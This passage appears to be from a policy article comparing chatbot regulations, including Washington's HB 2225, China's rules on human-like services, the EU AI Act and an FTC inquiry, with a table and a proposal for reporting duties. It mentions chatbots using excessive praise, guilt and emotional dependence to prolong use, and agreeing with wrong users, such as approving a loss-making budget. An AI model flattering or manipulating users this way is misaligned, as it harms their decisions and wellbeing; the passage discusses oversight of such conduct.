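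Other measures regulate design more directly. Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in January 2026, bars companies from using certain manipulative techniques on minors, such as excessive praise meant to prolong use and displays of loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. China's rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred misleading information and emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions.

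The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A reply that keeps someone in a chat for another minute would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

| Measure | Disclosure, breaks and self-harm | Limits on engagement design | Protection of learning or accurate belief |
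|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All three | None in the final law | None |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Disclosure and self-harm | Listed techniques, for minors | None |
| China, December 2025 draft | All three | Dependence may not be a design goal | Only against misleading users into unreasonable decisions |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Only against deception likely to cause significant harm |

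None of these measures requires a chatbot to leave its users better informed or more capable. A chatbot could tell the coffee seller that it is an AI and suggest a break after two hours, but still approve a budget that loses $20 on every customer.

A legal duty to be accurate would be hard to write, because a regulator would have to rule on what is true in politics, medicine and private quarrels. A duty to report is more practical. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. A regulator could use the same power to ask which reward signals depend on usage or revenue, how often the model agrees with users who are right and with users who are wrong, and how many messages people send after they have said goodbye. Companies could answer these questions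 from records and tests they can already produce, and the regulator would not have to judge whether a chatbot's advice was good.
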